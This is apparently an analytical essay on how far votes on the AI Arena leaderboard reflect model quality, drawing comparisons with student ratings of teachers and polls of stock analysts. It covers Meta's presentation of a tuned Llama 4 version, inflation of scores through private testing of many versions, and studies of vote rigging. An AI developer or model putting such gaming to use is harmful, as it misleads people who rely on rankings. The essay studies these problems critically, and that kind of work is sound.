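Leaderboards may create the expectations that affect these ratings. Morabito and colleagues took the reasoning and creativity scores on their description pages from Arena's rankings. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) also imitated a leaderboard by offering people a choice between a five-star model and a more energy-efficient three-star model. Both were secretly GPT-4o mini. The 105 people who chose the five-star model gave it a median quality rating of 5.33, and the 68 who chose the three-star model gave it 5.00. But because people chose their own model,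 those who cared more about energy may have been harsher judges.

The closest thing to a comparison of blind and named opinions comes from August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Users complained so strongly that the company brought GPT-4o back as an option a day later. An anonymous developer then built a site where people could compare the two without knowing which was which. According to VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o*, a slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5.

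This doesn't show that the complaints were about the name. The people who posted results may not have been the people who complained. The site also told both models to write short answers without formatting, which probably removed some of the warmth that users missed. A better test would have all voters choose between the same pairs of answers, but show a random half of them the models' names first.

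Even specialists seem to be influenced by names. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, studied expert reviewers' ratings of more than 18,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a major AI conference. The conference hides authors' names, but reviewers can often find them if the paper is already online. On a scale of 0 to 10, papers from the most prestigious institutions scored about 0.45 points higher than those from the least prestigious when reviewers could not look up the authors this way, and about 0.64 points higher when they could.

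Most of the advantage therefore remained when the names were hard to find, which suggests that it mainly reflected better papers. The extra 0.19 points may be the effect of the names, or may understate it, since not every reviewer will have searched for the authors. But papers posted early may differ in other ways, and the extra advantage was significant for only two of Zhao and colleagues' three measures of a team's prestige. When they gave AI reviewers the same papers with different descriptions of the author, four of the five models scored the papers 0.2 to 0.6 points higher if the author was described as famous.

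The names had the most influence on papers near the acceptance cutoff. Analysts also often win or miss a title by a tiny margin, so a small advantage from a famous employer could decide who becomes a star.

However, hiding names doesn't remove a preference for a certain kind of answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI models ranked answers to medical questions and favoured their own. Showing them who had written each answer made this bias only about 8% weaker, so they were probably responding to a style or way of reasoning like their own. Hiding names on Arena likewise can't stop people from voting for a familiar style.

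### Voting before the results are in

Like Arena voters judging an answer, students rating a teacher know how clear and pleasant the course was, but not how well it has prepared them for later ones. Universities usually collect the ratings in the last weeks of a course, before the final grades. Researchers can then follow the students into later courses and see whether the highly rated teachers taught them more.

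Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied the records of 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy. The academy assigned students to teachers at random, so popular teachers could not attract better students. Every introductory calculus class had the same syllabus and exams, and each teacher marked one exam question for every student, so a lenient teacher could not raise the grades of just one class. All students, including humanities majors, then had to take further courses in mathematics and engineering.

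Carrell and West estimated each calculus teacher's effect on students' results in calculus and in the later courses. Teachers with better ratings tended to have students who did better in calculus (rank correlation 0.36) but worse in the later courses (correlation −0.31). The teacher who ranked last for results in the later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

Some teachers may have prepared students narrowly for the calculus exam, which all the teachers had seen in advance, while others taught a deeper understanding that was useful later. Or students with disappointing calculus grades may have worked harder afterwards. Carrell and West could not tell which explanation was right. The differences between teachers were also small, so the ranks of individual teachers are uncertain. A teacher one standard deviation better than average raised students' later results by only about 5% of the standard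 deviation among students.

Other research has mostly compared student ratings of teaching with exam results in the same course. In 1981 Peter Cohen combined many of these studies and found an average correlation of 0.43, which universities often cited as proof that students can recognise good teaching. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez, 2017) argues that small studies had inflated this figure. Two of them, from the 1950s, compared only five classes each and found correlations of 0.90 and −0.80. With five classes, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to be those with extreme correlations.

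When Uttl and colleagues adjusted Cohen's data for this problem, the correlation fell to 0.27. In their own analysis, which included newer studies, they found no significant correlation between ratings and learning. They suggest that universities focused on learning may want to stop using the ratings to measure how well teachers teach.

Defenders of student ratings reply that exam results are not the only thing worth knowing about a teacher. Benton and Ryalls (2016) argue in *Challenging Misconceptions About Student Ratings of Instruction*, written before Uttl and colleagues' paper appeared, that students see first-hand what happens in class over many meetings. They recommend using ratings as one of several sources of evidence. Benton and Li (2019) advise readers in *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research* to ask whether a critical study has identified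 a cause and whether its results apply elsewhere. Random assignment helps Carrell and West's study identify causes, but the study covers one subject at one military academy with unusually able students.

If teachers of the same course differ only slightly in how much their students learn, even careful students will struggle to rank them, so an inaccurate ranking doesn't necessarily mean that students can't judge teaching. Voters face the same difficulty when they compare analysts or AI models of nearly equal ability.

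Arena visitors often vote within minutes of reading an answer. Suppose a student asks for help with a calculus problem. One model gives a rule and the correct result, and the other explains why the rule works and leaves the last step to the student. The complete solution will probably feel more helpful that evening, but the explanation may help more in the next exam, which comes after the student has voted. Fund managers have more time to see how useful an analyst's work is before they vote.

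The comparison with student ratings of teachers is limited because students rate one teacher after months of classes, while an Arena visitor sees two answers to the same question side by side, which can make mistakes easier to notice. Many prompts also have no delayed effects, such as a request for the capital of Peru, where the answer will be no more right or wrong next year than it is today.

### When a vote is a good guide to quality

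A vote is most informative when the voter can check the work, has a reason to check it, and learns how earlier judgements turned out. A voter who could run a program but doesn't is no better informed than one who can't. Feedback helps voters notice their bad habits, such as trusting a confident tone.

The share of mistakes that voters catch can decide which model leads. In the earlier example, model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B answers 70%. Suppose voters who notice no difference in correctness prefer B's presentation 55% of the time. If voters catch every difference in correctness, A wins about 52% of battles. If they catch only one in ten, B wins about 54%. A leads only if voters catch more than about 72% of the differences.

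Code that a visitor can run comes closest to meeting the conditions. Suppose a visitor's program crashes when it opens an empty file, and two models each offer a fix. The visitor wants a working program, can run both versions on an empty file, and sees within seconds whether they still crash. After many such prompts, the visitor may also get better at judging code by eye.

But a fix can run successfully once and still be faulty. One of the fixes might stop the crash by skipping files without a warning, which could lose data months later. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment also approved wrong programs that passed their simple tests. Votes on code are therefore better evidence that a fix works today than that it will keep working, and they are even weaker evidence if visitors vote without running the code.

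Visitors who ask a medical question have a strong reason to want the truth but little ability to recognise it. Suppose someone with high blood pressure asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen every day for a sore back. One answer is reassuring, while the other warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of the drugs that treat it, and suggests asking a pharmacist. A worried visitor may prefer the reassurance. If their blood pressure rises weeks later, the rise could have other causes, and nobody will know what would have happened if they had followed the other answer. A pharmacist reading both answers could judge them far better, but would still have only one vote. For questions like this, checking the claims against medical sources adds much more than collecting more votes.

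A birthday poem needs much less checking, although the friend who receives it might disagree with the visitor's choice. Hiding the models' names is especially useful for this kind of prompt, because labels clearly affected people's judgements of literary style. Haverals and Martin cite an earlier study in which readers who did not know the source preferred AI poems to poems by acclaimed poets. These readers' choices were a good record of what they enjoyed, even if a critic might think they had poor taste.

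## Gaming of the polls by those who are ranked

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement gave it a score of 1,417 on Arena, high enough for second place. But the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. The released version came 32nd when Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

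Arena also published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version, whose answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference".

The 30-place gap exaggerates the difference between the two versions, because many models on the list had almost the same score. Length and layout seem to explain only part of the gap. Style control, which adjusts for them, moved the experimental version from second place to fifth, so much of its advantage probably came from other features. This comparison is rough, because style control might have moved the released version too.

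Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different tests, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He had little to do with Llama by then and was leaving after a dispute over the company's direction, so his interview is weaker evidence than the published battles. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained the models on test questions.

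Arena objected to how Meta had presented the model, not to the tuning itself. A customer who chose Maverick for its rank would have downloaded a different model from the one that earned it. Arena has since adopted rules to prevent this. Under the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a company that wants an early listing for an unreleased model must promise to release it within two weeks of the score and confirm in writing that the released version is identical to the one voters scored. Arena removes the model if the two differ. But a company can still tune a model to please voters and then release that same model.

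### Testing many versions and publishing one

The experimental Maverick was one of many Llama versions that Meta tested on Arena's visitors. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected a sample of battles from the site between January and March 2025 and searched it for unreleased models. They found 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from university laboratories. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, and they began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared in few battles.

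A company that tests privately can compare every version's score and publish only the highest. This inflates the published score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company enters several identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1,400. If each copy gets about 3,000 votes, its score has a margin of error of about 11 points. Some copies will score above 1,400 by chance and others below, and the company publishes only the highest score.

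| Identical copies tested | Average score of the best copy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 1,403 |
| 10 | 1,409 |
| 27 | 1,411 |
| 50 | 1,413 |

Near the top of Arena's November list, a gain of 11 points would move a model up four or five places on average. Luck affects scores more when there are fewer votes. If each score had a margin of error of 20 points, the best of ten identical copies of a model would score about 16 points too high.

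Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering the same small Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four. Arena had not made a mistake, but a company could exploit this kind of ordinary noise.

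They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. By a rough calculation, luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one version. This test is closer to what companies do, because they usually test versions that differ.

Suppose a company has 27 versions of a model, whose true ratings typically differ from their average by 20 points. After 3,000 votes each, the best score will be about 42 points above that average. About 39 of those points reflect a real preference among voters, which would show up again in new votes, and only about 3 are luck.

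### Why Arena and its critics disagree about the gain

Singh and colleagues give the simulated advantage from private testing as about 100 points for 10 versions in their summary of the results, but about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 13 points in the table for identical copies.

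These estimates measure different things. For the best of 20 versions to score 50 points above average, a typical version must be about 27 points from the average. That is nearly five times the random error in a score based on 3,000 votes, so most of a 50-point gain would have to come from real differences between versions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending Arena's position, also distinguishes luck from real differences. It argues that the effect of luck disappears as new votes arrive and that helping companies find their best version is part of a benchmark's purpose.

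Arena's figure is the better estimate of how much luck inflates a score. It doesn't show whether the rest of the gain is an improvement in quality, because voters may prefer a version for its correct answers or for its flattery. New votes on the experimental Maverick, for example, would have corrected any luck in its score but also confirmed that visitors liked its long answers and emoticons.

Arena has defended this kind of tuning, according to The Decoder, calling it "a positive thing" if private tests help models suit the preferences of millions of people. That fits Arena's aim of measuring preference, but it won't reassure someone looking for the most accurate model.

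The two sides also disagreed about whether the testing was secret. Singh and colleagues called it an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024, that any company could use them, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere in 2025. But it also promised to state explicitly in future that companies could test several versions at once. LMArena had therefore disclosed the private testing, but it was at best unclear that companies could test many versions, and a small laboratory that didn't know this was allowed could not have done it.

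### Unequal exposure and the value of the prompts

A company with more models in battles sees more of the prompts that Arena's visitors write. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. Individual models from these two companies took part in up to 34% of battles on their busiest days, while models from Reka, a start-up, never took part in more than 3.3%. If a model is in ten times as many battles, its margin of error is about a third as wide, and its maker may see ten times as many prompts.

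Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that it reweights the votes so that this doesn't bias the ratings. Reweighting can correct the effect on the scores, but Reka still gets fewer prompts because its models are shown less often. Hosting also affects how much data a company gets. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt sent to it, while the maker of a model hosted by someone else could request only 20% of the data.

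Some of the disagreement over these shares came from different definitions of "open". LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put their share at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' figure, given as 8.9% in their paper, covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% that went to other models with downloadable weights gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data helps by training a model on different mixtures of Arena conversations and other examples. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions on which an AI judge compares answers. The model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. It improved little on other tasks, which suggests that it learned to answer Arena-style questions better without becoming much more capable generally.

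LMArena fairly objected that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show how far a model would rise on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard ranks models in almost the same order as Arena, but that doesn't prove that a gain from training on Arena data would carry over to human voters. The experiment is still good evidence that the data has commercial value.

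Models can also lose exposure when Arena retires them. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena had officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the models that had disappeared without notice, 64% had downloadable weights or were fully open-source. Arena now publishes a list of the models it has retired.

### What Arena changed and what it still allows

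Singh and colleagues' main demand was that Arena publish every score, including those from private tests. They also suggested limiting each company to about three private versions at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Under its current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company may test several versions as long as the site has capacity. The company receives the results privately, can withdraw a version during the test, and doesn't have to publish the scores of versions it never releases.

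Once a model is public, the company can no longer stop the test, and Arena will publish the score. If Arena collected votes before the release, it marks the score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena had planned to use this label only when a company tested more than ten versions at once, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes. Arena now applies the label to the score of every model tested anonymously, but does not specify how many new votes it requires.

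New votes reduce the luck in a score only gradually if Arena counts them together with the old ones. If a model's score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 would typically reduce the error to about 5.5 points, and 27,000 would reduce it to about 1. Counting only the new votes would remove the bias at once, but the margin of error would be wider at first.

The April 2026 rules also let companies choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A company could use it to request the layout or tone that voters prefer. The current rules no longer include this permission.

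Companies can benefit from entering near-identical models even without secret tests. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, proved that entering extra public copies can raise a company's chance of coming first, even if every voter is honest and the Bradley–Terry model describes the voters perfectly. Each copy receives its own votes, so each has its own chance of a lucky score.

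Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models before seeing the voting results. If the votes put some of them in a different order, those models all receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company enters two identical copies, X and Y, and ranks X first. If X scores 1,395 and Y scores 1,405, both receive 1,395. If X scores 1,405 and Y scores 1,395, both keep their scores. A lucky score for Y therefore never raises X's score.

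Companies usually know something about which of their models are better, so their rankings could also make the list more accurate. But the proposal assumes that every version a company enters appears on the public list. It would not stop a company from testing 27 versions privately and entering only the one that did best.

### False votes

Choosing which versions to publish depends on real votes, but someone could also try to change the ranking with false ones. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study carried out with Arena's developers, used an offline copy of the site to see how many false votes this would take. Without bot protection or other defences, about a thousand were enough.

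At the time, Arena already used a service that blocks bots, limited how fast people could vote, and looked for malicious users. It was also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from software. According to the study, these measures make an attack much more expensive. However, some honest visitors will leave if they have to log in, and the ranking will lose their votes.

Filtering out suspicious votes reduces rigging but does not stop it. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), one filter reduced the effect of false votes, but the most effective strategies still raised a model by more than six places. Stricter filters also remove more honest votes, because an honest voter may disagree with everyone else.

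Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested several kinds of manipulation on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Individual methods raised some models by 15 to 20 places, and combining methods raised a model by up to 45 places. The researchers could also often identify which model had written an answer, so hiding model names protects less against deliberate manipulation than against ordinary voters' brand loyalty.

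The largest gains in the test required adding false votes equal to about 10% of the total. On Arena's November list, which had more than 9 million votes, that would be over 900,000. Gains of two or three places took less than 2% in the test, and closely matched models might need much less. We therefore can't tell from these figures how many votes an attack on today's list would take.

Fleisig and colleagues examined one method that works with honest votes. A model's supporters can ask only the kinds of questions that it answers unusually well and then vote for the better answer. Arena would have trouble treating this as fraud, because a visitor who always asks about chemistry may be a chemist who isn't trying to influence the ranking.

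These experiments all altered copies of Arena's records or simulated the site. They are strong evidence that someone could manipulate a poorly protected leaderboard, but they don't show that anyone has done so on Arena. In the Llama 4 case, however, Meta's announcement and Arena's published battles document what happened.

### When two votes decide first place

A ranking can depend on very few votes even if nobody cheats. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest number of results whose removal would change first place on several AI leaderboards and, for comparison, in two sports.

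| Ranking | Results removed | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Arena's section for models that search the web | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| Men's professional tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Removing the two Arena votes moved one version of OpenAI's GPT-4 from second place to first, above another version. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. A defeat lowers a model's rating almost twice as much when the model had a 90% chance of winning as when its opponent was its equal.

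Removing two votes at random would almost never have this effect. Huang and colleagues chose the most influential votes after seeing all the results, and the two versions were already almost tied. Their finding is a good reason to ignore a tiny lead, but it is not evidence of fraud, and it doesn't show that two new votes would change the order today. Basketball ratings are also fragile by this measure, although the public can't add games to the record the way it can add votes to a leaderboard.

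MT-bench was the hardest of the AI rankings to change by removing votes. Huang and colleagues think this is because its judges are experts who compare answers to 80 carefully designed questions. But MT-bench covers only six models, and wide gaps between competitors also make a ranking harder to change. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the stability comes from the experts.

Careless votes also add noise. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 135,634 Arena votes from 2025 and found more than 1,000 battles in which the visitor typed only a greeting, such as "hi there". The two replies were often nearly the same, but visitors still picked a winner 79% of the time, compared with 72.5% across all battles. These votes are too few to matter much in a rating based on many thousands of votes, unless they consistently favour one model's greeting, but they could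 easily outnumber the votes that separate two nearly tied models.

### Campaigns for analysts' votes

Stock analysts know who votes in their polls, so they can influence the result more easily by courting real voters than by inventing fake ones. They can ask a fund manager for a vote, or give extra service to the managers whose votes count most. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on analysts' campaigns for votes as early as 1988. Such a campaign can be legitimate, because the All-America poll asks voters who has been helpful and an analyst may campaign by being more helpful. But help given just before the vote may win more support than its value over the whole year justifies.

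The stakes are especially high in the contest run by the Chinese magazine *New Fortune*. Chen and Lu cite anecdotal evidence that winning could raise an analyst's yearly income by more than $1 million. In 2014, about 2,700 investment professionals from 870 institutions voted on more than 1,500 analysts. Because there are so few voters and large funds' votes carry extra weight, an analyst can realistically contact many of the people who will decide the result. Arena's visitors are too numerous and anonymous to be contacted in this way.

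The only explicit criteria *New Fortune* gave voters were also the quantity and quality of analysts' reports. In its surveys, voters said they valued original ideas, a sound understanding of the market and timely communication. An analyst who calls more often may therefore be improving a service that voters value, which makes it hard to distinguish lobbying from good service.

Brokers decide which of their analysts appear on the ballot, much as a laboratory chooses which model to publish. But brokers have less opportunity to exploit luck, because they don't receive a private vote count for each analyst before choosing, whereas a laboratory can first try several models on Arena's voters.

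Analysts' service to fund managers may have become an exchange of favours in the Chinese contest that Hirshleifer and colleagues studied. Fund managers tended to vote for analysts who publicly recommended shares that the managers were selling, but the study does not prove that anyone exchanged a vote for a recommendation.

In 2018 brokers withdrew from the *New Fortune* contest, the magazine suspended the vote, and new rules followed. Analysts' forecasts improved when the contest stopped, but that doesn't show how many votes anyone had obtained improperly.

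Chen and Lu found signs of another abuse, trading on the results before they were public. About a week before the announcement, *New Fortune* told finalists that they had been successful and required them to keep it secret. During that week, shares recommended by analysts who had narrowly become finalists rose more than shares recommended by those who had narrowly missed. After the announcement, the difference reversed.

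An investor who knew the list of finalists in advance could have earned about 0.18% a day over ten days, after adjusting for risk, by buying stocks linked to the finalists early and later selling those linked to analysts who missed the list. Chen and Lu searched the internet and found no list published in advance. They think institutional investors may have received leaked names. The pattern in prices supports this, but it doesn't show who leaked the names or who traded on them, and it isn't evidence that the votes were false.

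Companies whose models Arena ranks can also learn their results early. Under the rules LMSYS (2024) published, a company could ask for its model's rating one day before the public saw it. Companies now also receive private scores for unreleased models. Advance notice can help them catch mistakes, but it also gives them information that would be useful to anyone trading on the outcome.

### When the ranked pay the ranker

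Arena also earns money from some of the laboratories it ranks by selling them evaluations. According to Constantin, it competes for this business with Surge AI, Scale AI and other companies that supply human judgements for improving models. A laboratory can therefore pay Arena to learn how visitors respond to its models and then use the results to do better in Arena's public ranking.

Arena could favour a good customer without changing any votes, because it decides how often to show each model, when to retire one and when a score has enough votes to publish. These decisions affect how much data a company receives and how precisely Arena measures its models. The documented disputes contain no evidence that a payment has changed a model's rank, and the large differences in exposure that Singh and colleagues found predate the paid service.

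Outsiders could use Arena's public code and votes to find an error in the formula, but they couldn't check which model versions a company had tested privately or whether a paying customer had received more help than a rival. Publishing the number of private tests and each company's share of battles would make favouritism easier to spot without revealing any visitor's conversation.

Arena's critics at Cohere and Surge AI have commercial interests of their own, so their evidence needs careful checking, as does Arena's defence. But those interests don't justify dismissing the 27 private Meta models, since Arena didn't dispute their existence in its reply.

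Competition could discourage a ranking company from favouring its customers, but Arena has few competitors. Constantin reports that Yupp, the only other start-up that asked the public to choose between AI models, closed in March 2026 after raising $33 million. A laboratory that distrusts Arena's ranking can still publish results from fixed tests, but it has few other places to win a large public vote.

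## Changing who votes, or measuring results instead

Financial analysts can also be ranked by their results instead of by a poll of fund managers. The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing such a list in 1993, and StarMine, a financial data business, began giving yearly awards in 1998. The two use very different formulas, which Kucheev and colleagues describe.

The *Journal* scored each analyst for the previous year by adding up the one-day returns on the analyst's recommendations. Each return ran from the day before a recommendation to the end of the day it came out. Suppose a company reports excellent profits before the market opens, its shares jump 8%, and an analyst upgrades them at noon. The analyst's score rises by 8 points, although a client who bought at noon missed the jump. An analyst who recommended the same shares a week earlier gets no credit for the jump. Adding up the returns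 also favours analysts who make many recommendations. Twenty that gain 0.5% each are worth 10 points, while five that gain 1.5% each are worth 7.5.

StarMine gives two kinds of award, each to three analysts per industry. For both, it first checks whether the shares an analyst preferred did better than the others the analyst covered. It then chooses Top Stock Pickers by the returns on their buy and sell recommendations relative to the industry, and Top Earnings Estimators by how accurate and early their profit forecasts were. Many Wall Street firms use StarMine's rankings when setting analysts' pay, according to research that Kucheev and colleagues cite. The bank that Groysberg and colleagues studied did not track accuracy at all, so practice seems to vary between firms.

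### Four rankings compared

Kucheev and colleagues followed 177,308 recommendations on 5,109 US companies between 2002 and 2013. They simulated an investor with no early access to the news who bought each newly recommended share at the close of the announcement day, held it for 30 days, and bet against shares that analysts rated "hold" or "sell". The table shows the monthly alpha from following each group in the year after its ranking came out.

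| Ranking | Basis | Monthly alpha |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | One-day returns | 1.58% |
| StarMine Top Earnings Estimators | Forecast accuracy and timing, with a check on returns | 1.52% |
| All-America Research Team | Fund managers' votes | 1.42% |
| StarMine Top Stock Pickers | Returns over the year | 0.99% |
| Analysts on none of the lists | | 0.86% |

The *Journal*'s first place is weaker than it looks, because its stars led only when the investor held shares for 30 days. Over periods of 45 to 180 days, the Top Earnings Estimators did best. And on buy recommendations alone, the four groups of stars did not differ significantly in the year after selection.

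The order changed when the researchers later redid the comparison with more companies and separated "hold" ratings from sells. The Top Earnings Estimators came first with 0.97% a month, the *Journal*'s stars earned 0.63%, and the All-America stars earned only 0.14%, less than unranked analysts. The All-America stars fell behind on their sell recommendations. Their buys earned 0.32% a month, the same as the Top Earnings Estimators' buys. Together, the two versions support StarMine's earnings ranking more strongly than the *Journal*'s.

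Emery and Li, by contrast, found that the *Journal*'s stars made significantly worse recommendations than other analysts. Both findings can be true because their data overlap by only about three years and their measures differ. Emery and Li's score penalised volatile returns, while Kucheev and colleagues measured the size of the return. In the first version of their study, Kucheev and colleagues also compared analysts only on companies that at least one star followed.

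### Luck, eligibility and risky calls

Much of the performance that a yearly ranking of returns rewards does not last. In the year that the *Journal* used to choose its stars, their recommendations earned 3.29% a month, 2.39 percentage points more than those of unranked analysts. The next year their lead fell to 0.72 points, a drop of about 70%. The recommendations of the Top Earnings Estimators earned 1.38% a month in the selection year and 1.52% afterwards. StarMine had chosen these analysts largely for their forecasts, so a lucky year for their share picks had less influence on who won.

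Forecast accuracy also seems to persist. Kucheev and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Kerl and Ohlert in which StarMine's winners continued to forecast earnings more accurately than other analysts, though their share price targets were no more accurate.

A formula also needs rules about who can enter, and the *Journal*'s rules excluded many analysts at small brokers.

Ranking by returns also gives analysts a reason to take risks. Suppose an analyst needs to beat the industry by 15 points to make the list, and two analysts have no skill. One makes cautious picks whose results typically vary by 10 points, and the other makes bold picks that vary by 20. The cautious analyst has about a 7% chance of making the list, and the bold one about 23%. The bold analyst is also more likely to do terribly, but the list names only the best, so a terrible year is no worse for an analyst's ranking than an average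 one. Voting does not necessarily remove this incentive, since fund managers tend to overlook a star's bad calls.

### Changing the questions and the voters

Fixed tests already rank AI models by measured results, but these tests have their own flaws, so several projects have kept the vote and changed the questions or the voters.

Arena's expert ranking changes the questions. In December 2025 Arena compared how models did on "general" and "expert" prompts, concentrating on the difference between models that reason at length before answering and models that don't. Arena (2026) recommends the expert set for telling the strongest models apart. Strong models answer easy questions equally well, so those questions separate them poorly.

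Scale AI found that in its SEAL Showdown ranking, Claude models with extended reasoning beat the same models without it on harder prompts but had no consistent advantage on the rest. Hard prompts were too rare to change the overall result. A ranking restricted to hard prompts would therefore favour the reasoning versions and be useful to someone with hard questions.

Selecting hard prompts makes differences between models larger, but it doesn't make voters better at seeing them. A student can paste in a graduate-level problem without knowing which answer is right. Selection also leaves fewer votes.

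SEAL Showdown changes who votes. Scale AI verifies its users, allows each person one account, and knows their age, education and continent. People use its chat application for their own purposes, and the application occasionally offers them a comparison between an answer from the model they were already using and one from another model, with both names hidden. They can skip the comparison only before they see the answers, so they can't avoid voting just because the choice is difficult. Scale AI adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula to account for any advantage the current model has.

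This design spreads influence more evenly. People with fewer than 20 battles account for 95.3% of all battles on Showdown, whereas the most active 1% of Arena's voters cast 22% of the votes in 2023 and 2024. The conversations are also less technical, and coding makes up 12.4% of prompts. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat led with 1,113 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 with 1,094.

However, Showdown's voters are no more representative of the general public. Their median age is 31, 89% have a college degree, and 57% have a graduate or professional one. They still preferred longer answers, richer formatting and slower responses, so education alone does not seem to remove the effect of presentation. Scale AI's figures can't show whether education weakens it, because the models and prompts differ from Arena's.

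Knowing who voted does make it possible to correct for the mix of voters, which Arena's anonymous votes do not allow. Suppose people with advanced degrees prefer model X to model Y in 60% of battles, and everyone else prefers X in 45%. If 57% of voters have advanced degrees, X wins about 54% of battles overall. In a population where only 15% have them, X would win about 47%, and Y would lead. A ranking could weight its votes to match that population if it had enough voters from each group.

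Scale AI also set rules that address some complaints about Arena. It does not give outside companies the votes behind its ranking, and it withholds similar data until the data is at least 60 days old. It ranks only publicly available models and announces 30 days in advance when it will remove one. But Scale AI sells training data to AI developers, so it has a conflict of interest much like Arena's.

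### Letting each user choose the weights

A leaderboard could also let its readers decide which questions count. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung and colleagues sorted their sample of Arena votes from 2025 into 400 narrow topics within 53 broader ones. They then built a tool that lets users select and weight topics and see how the ranking changes. Someone choosing a model for a school tutoring service could drop programming, which made up about 30% of the prompts, and give extra weight to history and science.

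A leaderboard's rankings can change a great deal depending on the topic. Rankings for home maintenance and server questions correlated with the overall ranking at above 0.93, but the ranking for data processing and analysis correlated at only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, but three made the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, was 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 battles and lost 30.

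Narrow topics have fewer votes, and so wider margins of error. If a model's overall rating has a margin of 5 points, its rating on a topic with 2% of the votes would have a margin of about 35. Some of the jumps between topics will therefore be due to chance, but MiniMax-M1's record in mathematics is far too strong to be explained that way.

Choosing the weights also doesn't make any individual vote more accurate. Jung and colleagues examined battles over 2,143 math problems with definite answers, on which two AI graders agreed about whether each model was right. In 23% of these battles, only one of the two answers was correct, and voters chose it 74% of the time. The problems they misjudged involved things like discounts, taxes and square roots. If the other 26% of votes all went to the wrong answer, and voters who missed the error were equally likely to pick either answer, then voters noticed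 the error about half the time. If some of that 26% were ties, they noticed it more often.

The earlier example in which the less accurate model ranked higher assumed the same share. But the 74% comes from problems easy enough for AI graders to agree on, so it may not hold for harder mathematics or other subjects. In 67% of the battles both answers were correct, and voters still picked a winner in 56% of those. A teacher who ranks the models on mathematics alone would get a more relevant ranking, but it would still depend partly on how the models explain their answers.

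Ten people with professional or academic experience of AI tried the tool in 45-minute interviews. Their comments suggest that it helped them look beyond the overall ranking. Jung and colleagues did not test whether it led anyone to choose a better model.

### Asking voters for criteria and reasons

Arena asks voters for one quick preference. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked much more of its paid annotators. It aimed to rank 15 models on social intelligence, which includes understanding what someone feels and responding well. Two models played the same character in a scene, for example a founder meeting a former colleague whose job is at risk, and the annotators compared their replies.

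The annotators followed written criteria. An answer that misread a character's feelings or intentions lost that part of the comparison, however good it was otherwise. Invented facts also counted against an answer. Annotators had to justify each judgement by pointing to something specific in the text, so "clearer" was not an acceptable reason. At least three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Reviewers checked a sample of every annotator's work and discarded the whole batch if less than 75% of the sample passed.

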